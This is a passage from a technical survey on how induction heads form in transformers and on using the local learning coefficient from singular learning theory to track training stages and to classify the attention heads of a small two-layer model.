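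### Many heads on both sides of the circuit

An induction circuit can contain more than one previous-token head and one induction head. In the full model that Singh and colleagues studied, all eight second-layer heads acquired some induction behaviour, and three first-layer heads attended to the previous token. The researchers tested pairs made of one head from each layer by switching off all the other heads in both layers. They kept the second layer's value vectors from the intact model so that the test measured only the matching. One first-layer head worked with three second-layer heads, and the strongest second-layer head worked with any of the three previous-token heads. The best pair reached 90% accuracy.

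Because of this redundancy, removing heads one at a time can make them look unimportant. Removing the strongest second-layer head lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other barely affected it. But the strongest head alone reached 98%, and the other seven together also reached about 98%. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one second-layer head from the start, each of the eight heads could learn the task, but later than the full network did. The extra heads therefore speed up learning, even though the finished model doesn't need them.

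The remaining five first-layer heads feed the values that the induction heads copy, which is called V-composition. When Singh and colleagues removed these five heads but kept the second layer's attention patterns, accuracy fell to 34%. Removing the three previous-token heads in the same way left accuracy at 99.85%, since they act almost entirely through those patterns. Elhage and colleagues had found almost no V-composition in their two-layer language model, so how much a circuit relies on it may depend on the task.

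Which heads end up in the circuit also depends on their starting weights. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studied a model with three layers and one head per layer, where any two layers can form an induction circuit. Varying two of the starting weights changed which of the three possible circuits formed. A weight could also help a circuit it wasn't part of. For example, the circuit in layers 1 and 2 seemed to need a large starting weight in the circuit in layers 2 and 3, probably because the circuit in layers 2 and 3 suppressed the one in layers 1 and 3.

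### Why smooth parts can give an abrupt whole

A toy calculation shows how the interaction produces a plateau. Suppose a model's performance is the product of three weights, one for each subcircuit. The target is 1, and the loss is half the squared difference between the product and the target. Under gradient descent, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two. If all three weights have the same value s, then

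ds/dt = s² (1 − s³)

While s is small, the second factor is close to 1, so ds/dt is about s². 1/s then falls by about one per unit of time, so the plateau lasts about 1/s₀ units, where s₀ is the starting value of s. That is 10 units if the weights start at 0.1 and 100 if they start at 0.01.

Clamping has a simple counterpart here, which is to set some of the weights to 1 at the start. With one weight left to learn, it approaches 1 exponentially and there is no plateau. With two left, there is a plateau, but it lengthens only with the logarithm of the starting value. The table gives the time until the product reaches half its target:

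| Weights left to learn | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Two | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Three | 9.1 | 99 |

If three weights start at 0.1, each doubles in the first five units of time, but their product is still only 0.008. The product later rises from 10% to 90% of the target in about two units. This rise takes just as long if the weights start at 0.01, but it then occupies a fiftieth of the total time instead of a fifth. A plot of the second run would look like a long flat line followed by a step.

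Singh and colleagues extended an earlier two-part model by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris, using a version of this model in which the three quantities are vectors. They proved that the point where all three vectors are zero is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but some directions still lead downhill. They also argued that this point becomes harder to leave as the number of interacting parts grows.

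The toy model would also explain why smeared keys made the jump happen earlier in the 2022 experiments. They supply the previous-token step, so one factor of the product is in place from the start. But the figure of 1/s shouldn't carry over to real training. Singh and colleagues' transformer, like most language models, learns with a variant of gradient descent called Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. Very small gradients therefore still produce sizeable steps, which should shorten the plateau. The toy calculation helps explain why a plateau exists and which changes shorten it, but it can't predict how many updates a model will need.

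### Three numbers and the order in which they grow

Singh and colleagues chose their toy model because its behavior resembled the loss curves. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* instead derived a small set of equations from a transformer. This transformer sees N items, each followed by its label, then one of those items again, and must give that item's label. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear output layer. Each attention layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it.

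If every item and label is a vector of length D, this transformer has 28D² weights, or 28,672 for D = 32. The proof that training uses only 19 independent numbers relies on symmetry. The vectors are random, so the data as a whole look the same after any rotation of the items, the labels or the position vectors. The average gradient must then also be unchanged by these rotations. This restricts each matrix to a multiple of the identity or, for positions, a mixture of the identity and one fixed matrix that links a label's position to that of its item. Each block of weights therefore reduces to one or two numbers, with three in total for the first layer, twelve for the second and four for the output. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that each update uses the average over all possible data, but the weights kept this structure in ordinary training with random batches.

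The three numbers that grow large, α, β and γ, correspond closely to the three subcircuits from the clamping experiments. α makes each label attend to the item before it, β makes the repeated item attend to the label that has picked up a matching item, and γ sends that label to the output.

When only these three parameters are trainable, γ grows first, then β, then α, the reverse of the order in which information passes through the circuit. At the start, both layers spread their attention evenly, so the second layer returns an average of everything in the prompt. The correct label contributes a small share of that average, so outputting the average is better than outputting nothing, and γ starts to grow. Once γ is large, attending to the right label improves the prediction. The first layer's average at each label already contains a trace of the item before it, which β can use to grow. Once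 β has grown, any increase in α makes the match much stronger, so α grows quickly. Singh and colleagues' plateau, where the model splits its guess between the two labels in the prompt, seems to be the stage after γ has grown but before β and α have.

The paper proves that γ takes time proportional to N and the whole circuit takes time proportional to N², so doubling the number of pairs makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. It uses a loose definition of formation, counting the circuit as formed once all three numbers exceed ½. With 16 pairs and α = ½, the first-layer head puts only 5.2% of its attention on the right item, compared with 3.2% for even attention. With β also at ½, the second-layer head puts 3.2% on the right label, compared with 3.1% for even attention, so the model can't do the task yet. The growth of α accelerates as α increases, so the N² rule probably also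 holds for the time until the model succeeds, but the theorem covers only the time until all three numbers exceed ½.

### Batch size and context length

In pretraining, the timing also depends on how much text the model sees per update. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on one billion tokens of web text, varying the batch size B (sequences per update) and the context length C (tokens per sequence). It tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head, fitted three straight segments to the curve, and took the bend where the score starts to rise as the emergence point.

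Across 35 models, including six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of updates before that point follows

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where e^13.26 is about 574,000. Each update covers B × C tokens, so the number of tokens is e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38. Doubling the batch size therefore gives about 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens, and doubling the context length gives 35% fewer updates and 30% more tokens. The number of parameters made no detectable difference.

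The researchers trained six settings of the 50-million-parameter model with three random seeds each. These are the averages, converted from the logarithms that they report:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates at emergence | Tokens at emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million |
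| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million |

Models with the same architecture, trained on the same text, formed induction heads after anywhere from 21 to 426 million tokens. Figures such as Olsson and colleagues' 2.5 billion tokens therefore describe one training recipe. Nor can the text alone be assumed to explain the gap between Xu's formation times, about 6 billion tokens on the Pile and 20 billion on DCLM.

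Pythia was trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula predicts emergence at about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. This is compatible with Xu's measurements on Pythia 1B, which had a strongly selective head by step 1,000. But the formula was fitted partly to Pythia, so the agreement is not an independent test.

The formula's correlation of 0.986 overstates how well it fits, because it compares predicted and observed token counts, and both contain the known factor B × C, which varies several thousandfold across the models. A better measure is its prediction of the number of updates for models left out of the fit, where it explains 77% to 93% of the variance. The exponents are also uncertain, since refitting on the six settings in the table moved the batch exponent from 0.37 to 0.47. The benefit of larger batches also fades. The formula predicts that going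 from 128 to 512 sequences cuts the updates by 40%, but the actual cut was 16%. The learning rate doesn't appear in the formula because the researchers used a single value for all the models they trained themselves.

Longer contexts delay the circuit under the N² rule but can bring it forward in pretraining, and the two tasks differ in what a longer context provides. In the small transformer, only the last token contributes to the loss, so adding pairs gives the model more positions to search without adding training signal. In pretraining, every token contributes, so longer sequences give more signal per update and more repeated phrases to learn from. The pretraining study suggests that both benefits level off, after which the difficulty of searching a longer context could dominate. In one series with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, emergence seemed to come later again at the longest lengths,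 but the researchers don't know whether this would happen in other settings.

### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

Induction heads help only if text repeats itself. Selecting passages so that a larger share contained a repeated pair of tokens made the induction score rise more steeply and end higher, but didn't significantly change when the rise began. When only 30% of passages contained a repeat, no induction heads formed.

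They define the frequency of repetition as the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence, and its reliability as how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and the last F has no token after it. The reliability is therefore 2 out of 4, or 0.5.

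They then generated artificial text with chosen values of both and trained 60 models on it. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, induction heads formed. With the values swapped they didn't, even though the text contained the same number of repeated pairs. This is what one would expect if the training signal depends on how often copying gives the right answer, because a head that copied in the swapped case would be wrong nine times out of ten. The fitted boundary between success and failure is

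reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

so the required reliability is about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1 and 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9.

This boundary does not hold for ordinary text. In the web text used for the main experiments, cut into sequences of 64 tokens, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on these sequences do form induction heads. The likely reason is that repetition in real text is uneven. A surname is far more likely than "the" to reappear with the same neighbours, whereas the generator gave every token the same chance of repeating. The researchers leave open whether their generator sensibly simulates natural text in this respect. Their experiment supports the view that reliability matters more than frequency, but its threshold values apply only to the artificial text.

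Repetition alone wasn't sufficient, either. When the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before it, no head learned to attend to the right position, even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9. Other measures did show some copying in these models, and the researchers couldn't explain the discrepancy. Near the boundary, induction heads formed only when the text had both a language-like skew towards a few common tokens and groups of similar tokens.

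Repeated pairs are widespread, which would also help to explain why induction heads in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* kept developing when 95% of the training samples in the critical interval were masked. The remaining 5% would still contain repeats.

The number of characters and the number of labels in the training data affect different subcircuits. Singh and colleagues varied each number in their task while clamping two subcircuits at a time. With more characters, the query-key match took longer to learn because the head had more characters to tell apart, but copying was unaffected. More labels slowed copying but not the match. Either change delayed the jump in the full model. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models. The pretraining study found a second reason to expect this. Tokenizers with smaller vocabularies split words into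 more pieces, which produced more repeated tokens in most of the texts it examined. Neither study trained language models that differed only in vocabulary size, so the prediction remains untested.

### Earlier emergence and the final loss

Induction heads improve prediction, but in the pretraining study the models that formed them earliest did not reach the lowest final loss. The study compared models trained with a context of 1,024 tokens and batch sizes from 4 to 512. The researchers trained every model on the same billion tokens and evaluated it on passages of 64 tokens, so that a longer context gave no advantage in the test. As the batch size rose to 64, the induction heads emerged after fewer updates and the final loss fell. Above 64, the heads still emerged slightly sooner, but the loss rose again.

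The researchers relate this to the critical batch size, the point beyond which a larger batch hardly improves the estimate of the gradient. With a fixed amount of text, larger batches also mean fewer updates. At a batch size of 512, the run has only about 1,900 updates, and the induction heads appear after about 810, more than 40% of the way through. At a batch size of 16, the run has about 61,000 updates, and the heads appear after 5% of them. Induction heads can therefore appear after fewer updates but later in the run. The researchers didn't test whether models whose induction heads emerge at different times end up with different abilities.

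## The local learning coefficient and its refined version for single heads

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how precisely a model's weights must be set to keep its current loss. Unlike an induction score, it doesn't require a target pattern, so it can detect a change in the model before anyone knows what changed. The refined version applies the same measurement to a single attention head.

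The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give identical predictions. An attention head has this property because its attention depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product, so doubling W_Q and halving W_K leaves the attention unchanged. Watanabe defined the learning coefficient for the whole space of possible weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defined it around one particular setting, such as the weights in a checkpoint, and introduced an estimator that works on large networks.

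### Complexity as a shrinking volume

Let w* be the model's current weights, and suppose for now that no nearby weights have a lower loss. Draw a small ball around w*, and let V(t) be the volume of the weights inside it whose loss is within t of the loss at w*. As t approaches zero, this volume follows

V(t) ≈ c t^λ (log 1/t)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number. In the simplest cases m is 1 and the logarithm drops out. Comparing the volume at t with the volume at t/2 isolates λ:

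λ = −lim_(t→0) log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)]

Picking out a region half as large takes one more bit, so the LLC is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerated loss halves.

With one weight and a loss of w², the weights within t run from −√t to √t, an interval of length 2√t. Halving t from 0.01 to 0.005 shortens it from 0.200 to 0.141, a factor of 2^(−1/2), so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the interval only shortens from 0.632 to 0.532, a factor of 2^(−1/4), and λ is 1/4. Losses with two weights work the same way:

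| Loss around the minimum | V(t) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 2√t | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 2t^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | πt | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ unused | proportional to √t | 1/2 |
| w₁² w₂⁴ | proportional to t^(1/4) | 1/4 |

The flatter the loss is along a direction, the less that direction adds to the complexity, and a direction along which the loss doesn't change adds nothing. Flatness here depends on the power of w, not on the width of the valley. A loss of 100w² gives an interval ten times shorter than w² does, but halving t shortens both intervals by the same factor, so λ is 1/2 for both.

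If each of the d weights contributes its own squared term to the loss, λ is d/2, half the parameter count, as in classical statistics. Neural networks have a lower λ. For example, the loss (ab − 1)² has two weights, but at a = b = 1 its λ is 1/2 instead of 1 because moving along the curve ab = 1 doesn't change the loss. W_Q and W_K trade off in the same way.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

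Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues' estimator instead moves the weights around at random near w* and records how much the loss rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of data samples and β is an inverse temperature, a term borrowed from physics. The samples come from a distribution that favours weights with a low loss and weights close to w*:

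p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2) |w − w*|²)

L is the loss and γ is the localization strength. The formula works because of the volume law. If V(t) scales as t^λ, the amount of weight space with excess loss near t scales as t^(λ−1), and the sampler draws each point in it with density proportional to e^(−nβt). The average excess loss is then λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. This calculation ignores γ, although γ matters in practice.

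Drawing the samples is the expensive part. Most researchers use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with added noise:

1. Start at w*.
2. Draw a batch of m training sequences and compute its loss and the gradient of the loss.
3. Change the weights by (ε/2) × [−nβ × gradient + γ(w* − w)] plus random noise with variance ε for each weight.
4. Record the loss, and return to step 2 until the chain has the planned length. The early steps, or "burn-in", can be discarded.
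5. Repeat with several independent chains, average the recorded losses, subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The gradient term pulls the weights towards a lower loss, and the noise pushes them away. Raising β strengthens the gradient term, so the samples stay at lower losses. Watanabe's theory sets β to 1/log n, but with a large n this forces a tiny step size ε, makes the gradient swamp the noise, and requires much longer chains. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) uses the batch size in place of n. With 100 sequences per batch, nβ is 100/log 100, or about 21.7.

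The localization strength γ keeps the chain from moving to a different solution. Without the loss, each weight would vary by about 1/√γ around its starting value. Hoogland and colleagues set γ to 100 for their two-layer model, which allows a spread of about 0.1.

### Five stages in a two-layer language model

Hoogland and colleagues, who first circulated their work as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, estimated the LLC of a whole model throughout training. The model has two attention layers, no MLPs and about 3 million parameters. They trained it on part of the Pile for 50,000 steps. They smoothed the LLC curve and used the points where it levels off as boundaries between stages. They then checked whether the model had changed in a recognizable way during each stage.

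| Stage | Last step | Change in loss (nats) | Change in LLC | What the model acquires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams: predicting from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common sequences of three or four tokens (multigrams) |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

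The evidence differs from stage to stage. At the end of LM1, the model's predictions are closest to a table of which token follows which, with a score 0.3 nats above the best possible. In LM2 the model begins to depend on its positional embedding, which encodes where a token stands in the text; before then, setting that embedding to zero makes no difference. The heads that later form the induction circuit also start to compose with one another in LM2, before this is clear from their attention patterns. Previous-token attention rises in two first-layer heads over LM3 and LM4. Prefix matching rises in two second-layer heads during LM4, and the model's gain from context rises at the same time.

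The single window that Olsson and colleagues described therefore splits into two stages. The order also differs from that in the small transformer whose induction circuit could be described by three numbers, where previous-token attention grew last. Previous-token heads can help a language model predict common sequences, so they probably receive a training signal before any induction head uses their output.

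Wang and colleagues describe LM5 as convergence, but the loss drops almost as much in LM5 as in LM4, though LM5 takes four times as many steps. Hoogland and colleagues' tests detected no change in LM5, which doesn't show that none occurred.

#### The stage in which complexity falls

In LM3 the LLC declines while the loss falls less than in any other stage. LM3 lasts only 2,000 steps, though, and its loss falls by about 0.09 nats per thousand steps, compared with 0.05 in LM4. The model therefore keeps improving at a normal pace while it gets simpler. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the simplification may have to do with heads starting to interact, but they don't know the mechanism.

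A second model, which learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt, gives a better clue to why the LLC can fall. Its LLC falls by 12.3 in one stage of training and by 44.1 in the next. Over the same period, many weights in its final layer normalization, which rescales the residual stream, go to zero. The output then no longer depends on many of the other weights, and weights that don't affect the output add nothing to the LLC.

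The reason to look for stages in the LLC at all comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every setting of the weights and updates it as data arrive. Watanabe proved that such a learner prefers the region of weights with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = n × loss + λ log n

Suppose one region has a loss of 2.0 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 1.9 and an LLC of 40. With little data, the learner prefers the simpler region. It switches to the more accurate and more complex one once 0.1n exceeds 30 log n, at roughly 2,300 samples. Switches of this kind raise the LLC. A drop in complexity at equal loss would also lower the free energy, so LM3 doesn't contradict the formula, but no theory of training predicts when such a drop should happen.

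Gradient descent follows a single set of weights, not a probability distribution, so the comparison is an analogy. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and leave establishing a causal link to future work. They found LM1 to LM4 in all five runs with different random seeds, so the stages are unlikely to be an accident of one run. LM5 split into two further stages in three of the five. The boundaries also depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the choice of a logarithmic time axis. Still, the LLC curve shows structure that is not visible in the loss curve. Statistics based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that measures curvature, missed three of the four boundaries in the straight-line model.

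### Refining the measure to one head or one kind of text

The whole-model LLC dates a change without locating it. Wang and colleagues, in a team that overlaps with Hoogland's, introduced two refinements and a combination of them:

| Measure | Weights that the sampler moves | Text that defines the loss |
|---|---|---|
| LLC | All | Training text |
| Weight-refined LLC | One component, such as a head | Training text |
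| Data-refined LLC | All | Another distribution, such as computer code |
| Weight- and data-refined LLC | One component | Another distribution |

They split the weights into v, the weights of the chosen component, and u, all the others. They hold u at its checkpoint value and let vol(t) be the volume of the settings of v whose loss on the chosen text is within t of the checkpoint's loss. The refined LLC is the limit of −log₂[vol(t/2)/vol(t)] as t goes to zero, the same halving formula as before. To estimate it, they apply SGLD steps only to v and compute both the gradients and the recorded losses on the chosen text.

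For a head, the weight-refined LLC measures how much information its weights hold about all the patterns in the training text, given the rest of the model. The combined version measures how much of that information concerns one kind of text, so a head that stores English phrases should score lower on code than on the full mixture. Wang and colleagues used the weight-refined curves to sort the heads of a small model into groups.

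Because the rest of the model stays frozen, the values of separate heads don't add up to the value for the whole. In the loss (ab − 1)², suppose a belongs to one head and b to another. Each weight alone has an LLC of 1/2, which sums to 1, but the pair also has an LLC of 1/2. Redundancy instead lowers the separate values. If another head does the same work, changing this one raises the loss less, so its refined LLC can be low even though its weights encode something intricate. A low value may therefore mean that a head is simple, unused or duplicated by another head, and ablations or attention patterns are needed to distinguish these cases.

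Changing the data introduces another complication, because the definition assumes that the weights minimize the loss on the chosen text. Weights that minimize the loss on a mixture of text will not usually minimize it on code alone.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The loss is still falling at training checkpoints, so they are not minima even on the training text. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the LLC is strictly undefined there and that it is surprising the estimator works at all. In practice, they find that the estimates are stable throughout training if localization is strong enough. They speculate that the procedure might be measuring the LLC of some other function, for which the current weights are a minimum, but they do not settle the theoretical question.

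When localization is too weak, the chain moves to a better solution, the average loss drops below the starting loss, and the estimate becomes negative. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) documents the same problem in a very small network. At points with a high loss, a badly chosen step size let the sampler drop into a lower-loss state. Smaller steps helped, but the sampler then needed more of them, and the researchers adjusted the step size by hand until most chains ran properly.

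Strong localization reduces this drift but doesn't eliminate it. If the loss has a constant gradient of length g, the sampler settles where localization balances the slope, which lowers the estimate by (nβ)²g²/γ. With Hoogland and colleagues' settings for the language model, that is 4.7g². A gradient of length 0.6 would lower the estimate by 1.7, slightly more than the whole decline in LM3. A gradient that grew during LM3 could therefore lower the estimate even if complexity did not fall, and it could do so in all five seeds. Ruling this out would require knowing the length of the gradient at each checkpoint. The estimate for the straight-line model is even more sensitive to the gradient, because Hoogland and colleagues sampled that model with weaker localization (γ = 13.3) and a higher nβ (66.7). The reduction there is about 334g², so gradients of length 0.19 and 0.36 would lower the estimate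 by 12.3 and 44.1. The weights that went to zero in that model are separate evidence that it did become simpler.

#### Unknown true values

Computing the LLC exactly is intractable for almost every network. The main exception is the deep linear network, a stack of weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them. Miki Aoyagi derived exact values for these networks in 2024. Lau and colleagues' estimates matched these values in networks of up to 100 million parameters, including at weights reached by ordinary training. They had no exact values to check their estimates against for an image classifier, so they advise comparing estimates only between models that share their settings and differ in one factor.

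*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always terminates with the correct learning coefficient for a polynomial in two weights. It can't be used on attention heads, which have tens of thousands of weights even in a small transformer.

The standard guarantees for the sampler, SGLD, also do not apply. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, proofs of its convergence assume that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with distance, or a similar condition. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this assumption when there are two or more layers. Earlier mathematical work proved that a simpler relative of SGLD diverges in such cases. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore tested five common samplers against the known coefficients of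 these networks. The best was a version of SGLD that rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, known as RMSProp preconditioning. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* reached the same conclusion after calibrating its own sampler on deep linear networks. The success of SGLD near a minimum remains unexplained, and these results may not carry over to transformers, because linear networks have neither attention nor softmax.

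The estimate may be wrong even if the chain runs forever. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) concludes that the estimator probably has a bias that depends on the step size, and lists the size of that bias as an open problem. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments on small networks, tuning them for numerical stability.

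#### Whether the ordering of heads survives

Given all this, Wang and colleagues claim only that the ordering is right: if one head's estimate is higher than another's, its true value is probably higher too. A constant bias would leave the ordering intact. Localization, however, affects heads unequally. For a loss of a·w², the estimator's expected value is

nβa / (2nβa + γ)

which is close to 1/2 only if 2nβa is much larger than γ. With nβ at 21.7 and γ at 100, the result is 0.49 for a = 100, 0.15 for a = 1 and 0.002 for a = 0.01, although the true LLC is 1/2 in all three cases. The theoretical coefficient ignores the width of the valley, and the estimate doesn't. A head whose weights strongly affect the loss can therefore rank above a head that is more complex but matters less.

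The estimates still measure how sensitive the loss is to a head's weights at a fixed scale, and plotting them over training can show when a head changes. But this problem makes a small difference between two heads' estimates weaker evidence that the heads differ in complexity. The ordering is most credible when it holds across several values of γ and agrees with evidence from outside the method, such as the number of phrases a head has memorized.

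### What the measurement costs in larger models

Hoogland and colleagues expect the number of sampling steps to stay between about 100 and 10,000 regardless of model size. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step with the same batch, and the sampler needs one extra copy of the weights in memory. For their two-layer model, they ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, and the full curve took about 200 hours on one A100 GPU. With fewer chains, it took about two hours on Google's TPU hardware.

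The refined version takes many times more compute, because it needs a separate estimate for every head at every checkpoint. Pythia 1B has 128 heads and 154 checkpoints, which makes 19,712 estimates. If each estimate used 4,000 steps of 100 sequences, with 1,024 tokens per sequence, together they would process about 8 trillion tokens, roughly 27 times as many as the model was trained on.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses far less compute per estimate. For a single head, it runs two chains of 160 updates on batches of eight 128-token strings, or about 330,000 tokens per estimate. At that rate, the same grid for Pythia 1B would need 6.5 billion tokens, about 2% of the training run. The loss counts only the positions where a closing bracket comes next, so the estimate is refined by data as well as by weights.

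The chain is too short to explore the distribution it is meant to sample. With a step size of 0.000025, 160 updates let a weight that doesn't affect the loss drift by about 0.06. At the localization strength used for single heads, 0.012, the distribution has a spread of about 9 in that direction. The result therefore depends on the chain's length and step size as well as on the geometry of the loss. The reported average also includes the burn-in, when the weights are still close to their starting point and the loss has hardly risen. If every head is sampled with the same settings, the estimates can still be compared, but they measure sensitivity to a short random walk more than a volume-scaling exponent.

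Two other studies suggest that the sampling scales to larger models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimated the LLC of Pythia models with a preconditioned sampler and found that it tracks how well the models can be compressed. This is a useful independent check because the LLC is supposed to count bits. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) sampled from the same kind of localized distribution for Gemma 2 9B, Google's open 9-billion-parameter model, with a step size of 0.0000001. It used the samples to measure how the model responds to changes in the data, not to estimate the LLC. Both results concern whole models, and neither tests whether the estimator ranks the heads of a large model correctly.

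## How sixteen heads came to differ in a two-layer language model

Wang and colleagues applied the refined LLC to a model small enough to check by hand what every head did. The model is the two-layer, attention-only transformer in which Hoogland and colleagues found their five stages of training. Each layer has eight heads, the residual stream has 256 numbers, and the vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so many ordinary words take several tokens. Each training step used 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 5 billion tokens over 50,000 steps.

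The researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 0:7 is the eighth head of the first layer and head 1:0 is the first head of the second.

### What each head does at the end of training

The labels come from attention scores and ablation, so they don't depend on the LLC. For each head, the researchers replaced the output with its average and searched 100,000 training samples for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most. A program then compared each of these tokens, and the position to which the head attended most, with four kinds of pattern in this order:

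1. Induction: the text repeats a sequence from earlier in the same context.
2. Bracket matching: the next token closes something that an earlier token opened. Besides brackets and quotation marks, this covers pairs such as "neither … nor" and "Why … ?".
3. Skip n-grams: the text matches a phrase with a gap from a prepared list, such as "prevent … from".
4. N-grams: the stretch from the most-attended token to the next token occurs at least twice among the examples.

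Each head got the label that explained the largest share of its tokens, even if that share was small. A head with 30% bracket patterns, 20% n-grams, 10% skip n-grams and 40% unexplained tokens would count as a bracket head. The researchers had already identified the previous-token and induction heads from their attention patterns, and checked the rest by reading examples.

| Heads | Type | What they do |
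|---|---|---|
| 0:1, 0:4 | Previous-token | Attend one token back. 0:1 matters most for proper nouns, 0:4 for dates and runs of spaces |
| 0:5 | Current-token | Attends almost entirely to the current token, for reasons that are still unclear |
| 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6 | Multigram | Predict common phrases |
| 0:7 | Multigram (brackets) | Helps predict closing brackets and quotation marks |
| 1:0, 1:1, 1:2, 1:4 | Multigram | Predict phrases such as "years ago" (1:0), proper nouns (1:1), dates (1:2) and news phrases (1:4) |
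| 1:3 | Multigram (brackets) | Completes "neither … nor" and abbreviations such as "N.A.S.A." |
| 1:5 | Multigram (brackets) | Closes brackets and quotation marks |
| 1:6, 1:7 | Induction | Continue repeated sequences |

Some labels are better supported than others. Bracket patterns explained 98% of the tokens for head 1:5, 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7. For 0:7, the researchers found cases by hand that the program had missed, such as capitalized text between runs of spaces.

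### Sorting the heads by their curves

Estimating a head's refined LLC at every checkpoint gives a curve. The sixteen curves look similar early in training and then diverge. To find out whether they diverge by type, the researchers grouped them with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. It treats each head as a point whose coordinates are its values on the Pile at all the checkpoints, followed by its values on computer code. The user chooses the number of groups, and the algorithm assigns each curve to the nearest group average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

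The researchers clustered the heads in each layer separately. In the second layer, splitting the heads into two groups put the two induction heads in one and the six multigram heads in the other. Two heads picked at random from the eight would be the induction heads one time in 28. Three other clustering methods gave nearly the same result, but they add little independent evidence because they used the same eight curves.

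With four groups, the six multigram heads split into three pairs. The two bracket heads, 1:3 and 1:5, form one pair. The other two are 1:1 with 1:2 and 1:0 with 1:4. The researchers saw no obvious difference in behaviour between these two pairs, but they report that 1:1 and 1:2 both help predict the spaces after a sentence and the token after those spaces, which might explain why their curves are similar.

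In the first layer, the clusters match the head types less closely. With two clusters, the multigram head 0:0 is grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. With three, either 0:5 or 0:0 splits off, depending on the algorithm. Neither result matches the types exactly, because the previous-token heads stay grouped with 0:0 in the first case and with 0:5 in the second. The paper's main text describes the clusters and types as coinciding, which is too strong for this layer.

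Wang and colleagues write that they could not have clustered the heads without the heads' training history. The full curve shows whether a head's value rose steadily or peaked early and then declined, which its final value does not.

### Why rules tend to score low and phrases high

In the second layer, the heads with low values at the end of training are those that follow a short rule, such as induction or bracket matching, while the heads with high values store many phrases. Among the multigram heads, the final value also tends to rise with the number of different phrases the researchers counted among a head's 1,000 most affected tokens.

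A toy calculation shows why storing phrases should give a head a higher local learning coefficient (LLC) than learning a rule. Suppose a head stores 300 phrases, each in its own weight, and the loss is the sum of (w − 1)² over these weights. Each weight adds ½ to the LLC, for a total of 150. If the head instead learns a rule that handles all 300 cases with one weight, the loss is 300(w − 1)² and the LLC is ½.

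Real heads fall between these extremes. An induction head has to tell 5,000 tokens apart, which takes far more than one weight. But those tokens share a residual stream of 256 numbers, so the same weights must serve many of them. The LLC is low when weights are shared this way, and a rule a person can state in one sentence might still have a high LLC if it needs separate weights for each token.

The ordering could also reflect how much each head affects the loss, because localization lowers the estimates of heads that affect it only slightly. A head that stores phrases from throughout the training text could therefore score high simply because disturbing it worsens the prediction of many tokens.

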